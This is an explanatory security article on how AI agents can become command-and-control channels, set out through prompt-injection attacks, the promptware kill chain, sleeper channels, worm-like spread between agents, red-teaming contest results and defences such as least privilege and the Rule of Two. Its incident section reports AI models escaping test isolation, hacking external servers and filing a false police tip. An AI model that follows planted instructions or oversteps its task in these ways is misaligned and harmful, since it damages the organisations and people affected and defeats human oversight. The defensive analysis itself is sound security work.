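# Treating an AI agent as a possible command-and-control channel: least privilege, protected guardrails, and OWASP and NIST guidance

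## What command and control is, and what an AI agent can do

Command and control (C2) is the means by which an attacker sends instructions to a compromised system and receives results. The term also refers to the stage of an intrusion after the break-in, when the attacker starts to operate. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending email, in pursuit of a goal. Companies install agents openly, while attackers set up C2 in secret, but in both cases a program inside the organisation receives instructions, acts on them with real permissions and sends something back. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads may therefore need to build little C2 infrastructure of their own.

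MITRE, a US non-profit that documents attackers' methods, lists the use of an AI agent for command and control (C2) as a technique in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. The entry, *AI Agent*, notes that agents often have tools for running system commands and reaching the internet, "making them capable C2 agents". How well that description fits a particular agent depends on what the agent can read, what it can do and where its output goes.

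### The parts of a command-and-control channel

MITRE defines command and control in ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks, as the techniques attackers use to communicate with systems they control inside a victim's network. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025), a study of how to detect such communication, describes a typical arrangement in which the attacker controls a server on the internet and at least one machine inside the network. That machine runs Beacon, a component of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. The server and the machine exchange messages as ordinary web traffic or as DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. The defender in this model can observe the traffic but cannot read its contents.

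A channel thus has a compromised machine, a path for instructions in and a path for results out. The compromised machine normally opens the connection, because firewalls tend to block uninvited connections from outside and let outgoing ones through. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, says that compromised machines typically must "beacon outbound" to a controlling server. The network security company Corelight quotes this passage as its definition of command and control.

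Commands and results need not travel by the same path. MITRE describes channels in which commands arrive through a popular website and results leave through another service, or are never sent back. In a two-way channel, the compromised machine might read commands from a public page and reply by posting a comment or updating a shared document. This traffic is hard to spot because the organisation's computers already visit those sites. Attackers also use legitimate remote-support software, which the victim's staff may have approved. A C2 channel can therefore consist entirely of software and services that the organisation trusts.

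Defenders have traditionally looked for regular check-ins, unusual destinations and unknown programs. The check-ins are called beaconing, which the security company ExtraHop defines as short, periodic messages from a compromised device asking for further instructions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint guidance from the cyber security authorities of five countries, recommends looking for programs that connect to the internet without a publisher's digital signature, connections on previously unused ports (the numbered entry points for network traffic), and patterns in the timing, frequency and size of connections. Much of this depends on a baseline, a record of normal activity for comparison.

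These signs are only clues. Elastic, which sells security software, points out that much legitimate software beacons too, and recommends using its beacon-finding method to narrow a search, not as a detector on its own. Many organisations are also poorly equipped to look for these signs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts the chance that an attacker's C2 succeeds against a small or medium-sized firm at 90%, with a range of 80% to 100%. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, based on the reasoning that few such firms restrict outgoing traffic to approved destinations and most would not notice the extra connections.

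An agent makes these signs even less useful. The organisation installed it, so it is a known program. Its normal work includes contacting mail, chat and payment services all day, and if it polls a mailbox every minute, its check-ins are regular by design.

### How an agent handles one request

An invented but realistic example is a customer support agent at an online shop. It reads incoming email, looks up customer records, issues refunds and posts to a staff chat. It has no tool for answering customers; staff write the replies from what the agent posts. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, outlines a similar agent that sorts support tickets and works beside other agents for billing and refunds.

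A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when other software, called the harness, gives it at least a memory and some tools. The harness passes inputs to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and applies limits. A tool call is a single request by the model for the harness to perform an action. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions that the software must meet while a task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to choose what enters and leaves the model's input; and controls such as limits and checks.

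Suppose a customer emails to say that a $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The email's arrival starts the harness, which combines the company's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any notes saved from earlier sessions and the email into one block of text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is text that names the record-lookup tool and the customer's address. Nothing has accessed the customer database yet. The harness reads the tool call, checks whether the agent may use that tool without anyone's approval, and runs the lookup with credentials that the company issued for the purpose.

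The harness then adds the customer's record to the text and calls the model again. The model responds with a call to the refund tool, giving the order and the amount, and the harness makes the payment and appends the confirmation. A third call produces a post for the staff chat. A fourth produces a closing remark with no tool call, so the harness stops. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents the same cycle in a working harness, which also checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has exceeded a set size and needs condensing.

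Every action the support agent takes passes through the harness, so the harness can block an action regardless of what text the model has produced. Gertler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit because they fail independently. Permissions determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness prohibits. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, programs and network connections that the agent's code can reach. A support agent can refund the wrong person without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules don't restrain code that has already escaped.

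The harness also affects how a given model behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary result from OpenAI that its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold when the company replaced its research set-up with the harness and instructions of a finished product. That ratio comes from one developer's evaluation and may not hold elsewhere. Still, a company has to examine the model and harness together to learn what its agent might do, and test results from someone else's harness are weak evidence about its own.

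### Where the support agent matches a channel

| Part of the channel | In a conventional intrusion | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of instructions | The attacker's server | Anyone who can write to the support address |
| Path in | Answers to the machine's outgoing check-ins | The mailbox, which the agent reads automatically |
| Compromised machine | A computer running the attacker's program | The agent, with its access to customer records and refunds |
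| Path out | Web or DNS traffic to the attacker's server | Refund payments, posts to the staff chat, and any outside address the agent's server can reach |

The path in is the closest match, since a support mailbox exists to accept text from strangers. The agent itself also fits. According to MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, another ATLAS entry, an attacker who takes control of an agent's behaviour effectively gains the agent's level of access. That entry covers agents with broad powers over the computer they run on, so the attacker can gain control of the whole machine. Taking over the support agent would give the attacker less, namely access to customer records and the ability to pay out money.

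The resemblance is weakest in the path out. A refund sends money to an outsider but very little information. A chat post stays among staff unless outsiders can read the chat or an employee acts on what it contains. If the shop later added a tool for answering customers, the agent could send records directly to whoever wrote in, and the resemblance would be complete. Because one new tool can make that difference, the list of an agent's connections matters more here than how sophisticated its model is.

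Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) define command and control more narrowly. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, they hold that C2 over a language-model application is feasible only when the attacker's influence survives between sessions and the application fetches untrusted content from the internet, including the attacker's new instructions. By that test, one malicious email that obtains one refund is fraud without C2. The distinction is more useful for describing attacks than for deciding what to defend, because someone who can email the shop at will can send new instructions every morning and leave nothing behind in the agent. Brodt and colleagues regard having to start again each time as a constraint on the attacker's scale and impact, but that constraint seems slight when the mailbox is public.

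### The basic terms of attack and defence

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an email to the shop might tell the agent to refund an order the sender never placed. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions has been hijacked. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, explains that current agents are vulnerable because they generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the material for the task into a single input. The kettle email reached the model this way, in the same block of text as the company's rules. Newer models resist better than older ones, but the problem remains unsolved. In a public contest with over 400 participants, described in CAISI's *Insights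 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026), attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models tested, though far more often against some than others.

Persistence means that an attacker's influence survives from one session to the next. For both AI and other systems, MITRE describes it as keeping access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. If, on Monday, a malicious email leads the support agent to save a note that a certain address always qualifies for refunds, the note will still affect the agent's decisions on Tuesday. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text planted in the agent's memory, which enters every later session, from text planted in a stored email or document, which takes effect only when the agent retrieves it.

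Least privilege, a defensive principle, means giving a user or program only the access its task requires, or "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" in NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege*. Under this principle, the support agent could open the record of the customer who wrote in but could not export the whole customer list.

A guardrail is any mechanism meant to keep an agent within its permitted behaviour, from a written instruction to an enforced permission check. A sentence in the shop's standing instructions forbidding refunds above $100 is a guardrail, and so is a payment system that rejects them. The payment system is much stronger, because a hijacked agent can disregard the sentence but its request for a $500 refund will still be rejected. IBM's *AI agent security best practices guide* calls written safety notes "soft guardrails" and acknowledges that they do not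 strictly enforce security. Gertler and colleagues likewise argue that a mandatory check must not be left to the model's discretion.

A monitor watches an agent's activity and raises alerts or stops the agent. For example, it might suspend a support agent after ten refunds in an hour. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised that such oversight may include alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to stop the agent.

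Egress control restricts the outside destinations a system can reach. The support agent's server, for example, might be allowed to connect only to the mail, payment and chat services. A NIST control reproduced on the reference site CSF Tools applies this principle to traffic in both directions, blocking everything by default and allowing only connections that are essential and approved. This would keep the support agent from reaching unapproved internet addresses, but it would not stop the refunds and chat posts, because they travel over connections the shop has approved.

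### OWASP and NIST

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose contributors publish free guidance on software security. Its best-known publications are lists of the ten most serious risks for a given kind of software, and there is now one for AI agents.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and security guidelines, many of them for federal agencies. For example, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) gives federal agencies recommended requirements for protecting sensitive government information on outside organisations' computers.

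For private companies the guidance of both bodies is voluntary, unless a contract or a separate law obliges a company to follow it.

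## How an agent comes to act against its owner

News reports about AI systems in intrusions describe three kinds of event. In the first, malware already inside a network uses a public AI service to carry its messages, without involving the organisation's own agents. In the second, an outsider hijacks the organisation's agent by planting instructions in something it reads. In the third, called an uninstructed action, an agent enters or alters a system outside its task although neither its operator nor an attacker asked it to. All three can produce similar network traffic, but they need different remedies. For example, a filter that catches planted instructions won't find malware or restrain an agent that oversteps its task unprompted.

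### Malware that uses an AI service as a relay

While investigating an intrusion in July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team found a malicious program it named SesameOp. The attackers had been inside the victim's network for several months, apparently to spy. According to Microsoft (2025), the program received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that developers use to build custom assistants. The attackers left a command in an OpenAI account, and SesameOp collected it, ran it on the victim's machine and posted the result to the same account. When the attackers had no command to give, the account held an instruction to wait.

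The attackers used OpenAI's service to leave and collect messages, much as others have used Gmail and Dropbox. Microsoft found that the program used none of the service's language model features, although some of its file names suggest an OpenAI agent. The attackers exploited no flaw in the service, so OpenAI had nothing to patch and instead disabled the account and its access key.

SesameOp was in real use, but the technique in *AI in the Middle* (2026) is a demonstration by the security company Check Point Research. Its researchers wrote a test program to stand in for malware on an infected computer. The program opened the public web page of an AI assistant, either xAI's Grok or Microsoft Copilot, and asked it to summarise a website that the researchers controlled. The assistant's request carried information about the computer to the website, and its summary brought back a command that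 opened the calculator.

Here the model itself fetched the page and reported its contents. The more important difference for defenders is that neither assistant required a login in February 2026, so there was no account to close, which is how OpenAI could cut off SesameOp. Check Point Research reported the problem to Microsoft and xAI, and recommends that providers require users to log in and let business customers see which addresses the models fetch. The company also expects future malware to use a model to decide what to do next, though it describes existing attempts as largely experimental and often easy to replicate with ordinary programming.

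Both techniques require the attacker to have already put malware on a machine, so even a company with no agents of its own is exposed if its computers can reach an AI service. A company that runs agents can't simply block those services, but it can check which program on which machine is connecting to them. Microsoft published a search that counts connections to OpenAI's address by device and program. A payroll server with no approved AI software would deserve a closer look if it appeared in the results.

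### How an outsider hijacks the organisation's agent

An attacker can start hijacking an agent without malware. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues use "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that exploit an application's language model to do what malware does. They divide a promptware attack into a seven-stage "kill chain", a security term for the sequence of steps in an intrusion.

The attack begins with initial access, when the attacker's text enters the model's input. At the online shop, this happens when the support agent reads a malicious email. Privilege escalation comes next if the attacker wants something that the model was trained to refuse or that the shop's instructions forbid. In conventional attacks this means gaining a more powerful account, but here it means jailbreaking the model, or getting it to disregard its restrictions. An attacker who requests an ordinary refund may not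 need this stage, because paying refunds is the agent's job.

Reconnaissance can also happen later than in a conventional attack, where intruders usually study a target before breaking in. Planted text can have the model itself examine which files, tools and stored data are within reach. An attacker who already knows the shop's software can skip this stage. Persistence follows, and then command and control, which lets the attacker change the agent's instructions later. In lateral movement, the attacker's influence spreads to other agents, users or systems. For instance, the support agent might copy the malicious text into the staff chat, where another agent reads and follows it. The last stage, actions on objective, is the resulting harm, such as a fraudulent payment or the theft of customer records.

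Brodt and colleagues mean the stages as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers may skip or combine them. They applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In their breakdown by period, 22 attacks covered four or five stages and none covered more. The three from 2023 covered two or three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 covered four or five. Many of the entries are researchers' demonstrations against commercial products, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers chose to attempt.

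### Why ongoing control needs two conditions

Brodt and colleagues identify persistence and the fetching of untrusted data as the two conditions for command and control.

An attacker gains continuing control of an agent only if an instruction that survives between sessions tells the agent to keep consulting a source the attacker can edit. The planted note about refunds in the support agent's memory survives, but the attacker can't revise it remotely, so its effect stays the same. If the agent could read web pages but had no memory, an email could send it to the attacker's page once, but no instruction would remain after the session to send it back.

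Only two of the 36 attacks achieved this through prompts alone. In October 2024, a demonstration against ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from pages on GitHub, a code-hosting site. In January 2026, an attack called Reprompt made Microsoft Copilot return repeatedly to an attacker's server for further instructions. Reprompt persisted only until the session ended, although the paper defines persistence as survival across sessions. This suggests that the paper's condition is too strict, because an agent only has to keep coming back for as long as the attacker needs it, and a session on an agent that runs all day might be long enough.

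Other attackers in the review got the agent to run code that installed conventional malware with its own command-and-control channel. The attacker then no longer depends on the agent's memory or on what it regularly reads, and clearing that memory would leave the malware in place. For an agent that can run code, the two conditions are therefore a poor test of whether an attacker can gain lasting control.

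### Instructions that take effect later

Injected content can also lie dormant in an agent's memory, a file, a scheduled job or a skill (a saved procedure or add-on that the agent can use). *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) defines a sleeper channel as an attack in which untrusted content enters an agent and causes harm later, with no further action by the attacker. The paper's examples involve OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two open-source agents that run continuously on the owner's computer and connect to messages, email and files.

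In the main scenario, a stranger's email recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks for the health check, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. A permission check based only on who made the request would pass, because the owner did ask for the job. Security engineers call a program with legitimate authority a confused deputy when someone else tricks it into using that authority for them. The job also runs outside the agent, so switching off the agent might not stop it.

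The evidence that this works is still limited. Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed leading model the stored note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's warning about untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid scheduling request containing the attacker's address. A two-stage version produced the attacker's outcome in 7 of 10 trials. These were short tests of a model's response, and the full scenario needs scheduling and outgoing network access that OpenClaw's baseline configuration does not include. Maloyan and Namiot have preregistered a larger study, with at least 200 runs per condition, to measure how often such attacks succeed. Still, the written warning gave little protection in these small tests.

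The proposed defence is a check outside the model that considers where information came from. It allows an action only if the owner trusts every source that contributed to it, or has approved that exact action through a channel the model cannot write to. In the health-check scenario, the stranger's email contributed to the scheduling request, so the check blocks it.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the rule holds under seven assumptions. One demanding assumption is that every relevant read and write passes through the system's checkpoints, but their working prototype covers five of the ten. The rule could also be burdensome. Because they count everything the model has seen in a session as a contributing source, the shop's support agent, which reads email from strangers all day, would need a person's approval for every refund. That might be acceptable for a small shop but would defeat much of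 the purpose of automating the work.

### AgentWorm

Planted instructions can also spread between agents. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentWorm*, using unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. An infected agent tried to persuade another agent in a shared chat to add the attacker's instructions to its startup configuration. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the instructions entered the configuration, ran after a restart and then appeared in the newly infected agent's messages to others.

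The instructions reached the agent through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace or a direct message. They told it to collect information about its computer, waste computing resources or fetch further instructions from a web address. The researchers ran 50 trials of each of the nine combinations of route and task on each of five models, for a total of 2,250. In each trial, an infected agent could make up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each.

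Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through add-ons succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Retrying raised the success rate considerably for some models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% by the last.

The instructions to fetch further orders succeeded in 57% of trials. They meet both conditions that Brodt and colleagues set for command and control, because they remain in the startup configuration and send the agent to a page that the attacker can edit. They also work without the agent's command line, so disabling only that tool would leave the channel open.

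In 90 further trials with five restarts each, no infected agent removed the instructions from its configuration. Kimi-K2.5 sometimes accepted the instructions but refused to run the resulting commands after a restart. Even then, an agent could pass the infection on in conversation, so blocking the harmful command protected its own computer but not other agents. When the researchers let infections travel through up to five agents in a row, the average chain was 4.8 agents long for add-ons, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Chains were shortest for direct messages because each model reworded the instructions slightly, which gradually made them less effective.

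Zhang and colleagues also project what might happen across a population of 40,000 agents, the approximate number of active OpenClaw installations. In their model, each infected agent meets *k* others per cycle and infects each with probability *a*, while owners clean up a proportion *γ* of infected agents. The infected share of the population then settles at

1 + ln(1 − *γ*) / ln(1 + *ka*).

If each infected agent meets five others per cycle (*k* = 5), owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle (*γ* = 0.05), and attacks succeed at the 40% rate measured for Kimi-K2.5 (*a* = 0.4), about 95% of agents end up infected. If owners clean up half of the infected agents each cycle, the share is still 37%. These results depend heavily on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. Infection persists only when *ka* is greater than *γ*/(1 − *γ*). With half of the infections removed each cycle and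 a 40% success rate, each infected agent would have to meet more than 2.5 others per cycle, and the shop's support agent might meet none.

OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped the attack completely when the researchers enabled it, but none of the real deployments whose public configurations they examined had turned on the controls that could break the cycle. The 63% success rate therefore applies to agents running with default settings, which seems to be how people run OpenClaw.

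### How often hijacking succeeds

The public contest that CAISI helped to analyse provides a broader measurement, covering 13 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted it with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of 271,588 attack attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

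Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing software, and let the participant control one piece of content that the agent would read. To succeed in most scenarios, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded most often, 4.8% of the time, against agents working with specialised tools, which are the closest to the shop's support agent. The rate was 3.1% for agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% for coding agents.

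Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real outsider would rarely have either advantage. But the rates may also make agents look safer than they are, because they count only attacks that the agent's reply concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those were excluded because the reply revealed something. If nobody reads an agent's replies, concealment makes no difference, and 16% is the more relevant figure.

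The averages also include beginners' attempts and early drafts, while a persistent attacker needs only one success. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. If each attempt had an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts if *p* were 0.5%, and after about eight if *p* were 8.5%. These estimates are rough because real attempts are not independent. Still, sending 140 emails to a public support address would cost an attacker almost nothing.

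Older tests, published by CAISI in January 2025, support the same conclusion. When CAISI tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. Attacks written specifically for the model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but they are still a good reason to distrust a test that uses only published attacks.

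Choosing a more resistant model reduces the risk but does not remove it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. All 13 models date from 2025, and Gray Swan has since run further rounds, the latest in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The original rates are therefore best read as a comparison among models of that time.

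### Attempts on the open web

A contest shows what motivated people can do, but not how often anyone tries it outside one. Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first searched for typical phrases, but most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. They then had the Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place and checked the results by hand.

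Most of the genuine examples were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business or to guide or repel automated readers. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an assistant delete its user's files. Google judged these crude and found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

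*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions used one of a few templates, and some targeted customer-support agents and hiring systems. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, models followed the planted instructions at most 8% of the time. That highest rate was for smaller models that received pages as plain text. Models complied less when the page's structure was preserved.

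Both scans found planted instructions on public pages, but they were rare and usually unsophisticated. That is reassuring for an agent that browses widely and has few powers. It is much weaker evidence about the shop's risk, because neither scan had access to private email, and an attacker who wants refunds would write directly to the support address. Google's scan also omitted most social media.

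### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the testing as routine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main actor was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

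Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI acknowledges that these actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. In a July 29 update to its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with the research groups METR and Redwood Research on a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour.

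Anthropic found a similar problem in records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The total had reached four by September, according to *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the cyber safeguards in its released products. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had connected it to the internet.

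The testers told Claude something false about the network, which contributed to what happened. Paganini also faults the models' reasoning and the safeguards. Anthropic has given METR wide access to the records for an independent investigation. Ordinary companies could make the same kind of mistake as the testers, for example by telling an agent that it is working on a test database when it is connected to the live one.

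The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, and had deliberately given it access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

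OpenAI's models broke through its network boundary. Anthropic's testers mistakenly believed they had one. The UK institute deliberately left internet access open and relied on the model to stay within its assignment. A company that limits its agents' network access should therefore check that the limit works and decide what an agent may do on the sites it is allowed to reach.

These incidents all happened while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute were running cybersecurity tests, which ask models to find and exploit weaknesses, with safeguards reduced or removed. They can't be used to estimate how often a support agent doing ordinary office work with normal safeguards would do anything similar. They do show that capable models can carry out a real intrusion with no attacker directing them, so an organisation can't assume that an agent is safe just because outsiders can't reach it.

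An uninstructed action also lacks part of a command-and-control channel, since no outsider is sending orders or waiting for results. A defender therefore has no attacker's server to block and no planted instructions to screen for. The remaining options are to limit what the agent can reach and to stop it when it goes too far.

| Case | Who gives the instructions | Path the instructions take | What would interrupt it |
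|---|---|---|---|
| Malware using an AI service as a relay | An attacker who already controls a machine in the network | From the attacker to a public AI service, which the malware contacts for its orders | Removing the malware; allowing only approved programs and machines to reach AI services; closing the attacker's account, if the service requires one |
| A hijacked agent | An outsider who can write something the agent reads | An email, web page, add-on or message enters the model's input, sometimes after waiting in memory or a scheduled job | Checking tool calls outside the model; requiring approval for changes to memory, configuration and schedules; blocking unapproved destinations |
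| An uninstructed action | The operator sets the task, but nobody asks for the harmful action | The agent chooses the action while pursuing its task | Network isolation that someone has tested; credentials limited to the task; a monitor that can stop the agent |

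## Deciding which agents to treat as a possible attack channel

The case for treating an agent as a possible command-and-control channel rests on four premises:

1. The agent reads content that outsiders can write.
2. It cannot reliably tell that content from its owner's instructions.
3. It has access to data or systems that an attacker would want.
4. It can send data out or change something that matters.

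If all four premises are true, an outsider can send instructions into the organisation and get something back without breaking into a computer. Any of the premises may be false, and the remaining risk depends on which one is.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of more agents than it seems. An agent that reads only company files still reads CVs, invoices and forwarded emails that outsiders wrote. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. The premise is false only if the company controls the origin of everything the agent reads, including its saved notes.

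An agent that meets that standard can still take uninstructed actions. Mijares Torres (2026) reports a recent case in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to police about a homicide. If the first premise is false, a company can stop worrying about text planted by outsiders, but it still has to limit what the agent can do.

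David C defends the second premise by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

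Some models have nevertheless become very hard to hijack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% rate would produce about 3% over 15 attempts, so multiplying the single-attempt rate somewhat overstates the risk from repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

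These numbers partly depend on the software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the share of attempts that hijacked the previous model, Opus 4.8, fell from 31.5% to 0.5% once Anthropic turned on its safeguards. A company that runs the same model in its own software may not get those safeguards.

Defences that work against known attacks can also fail when attackers adapt. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. When the researchers tuned attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and participants in a 500-person contest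 defeated all 12. AI developers still pay people to look for new attacks. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a three-week public bounty, which the company Reflection was co-sponsoring with other labs, for prompt injections against production agents.

The second premise is therefore a matter of degree. A 2% failure rate might be acceptable for an agent whose worst action is a $40 refund, but it would be hard to accept for one that could delete the customer database. If a model could reliably ignore planted instructions, outsiders could no longer use them to control the agent, and the company would only have to guard against the agent's own mistakes.

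David C's test for the third premise is to imagine giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. If the worst result is trivial, so is the worst result of a hijacking, at least for the agent's owner. An agent that has an email account but no access to company systems could still send fraudulent messages to strangers.

The fourth premise is often the easiest to make false. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, were open to data theft through planted instructions. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, without having to make the model resist the instructions.

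Those routes are easy to miss because any web request can carry stolen data, including one made by loading an image or by a user clicking a link. Even with every route closed, a hijacked agent can mislead whoever reads its output. For example, a doctored invoice could make the agent's summary show the wrong bank account, and an employee might send money to it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

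Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of the first, third and fourth premises, narrowed to data theft. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison assumes the second premise and concludes that users who connect their own tools should avoid the combination entirely. A single tool can create this combination. The GitHub connector that Willison describes could open private code, read public reports that anyone could file, and publish proposed changes.

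Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta took the idea partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes that project's 2019 rule that code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

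Meta illustrates its rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Developers can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. They can also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

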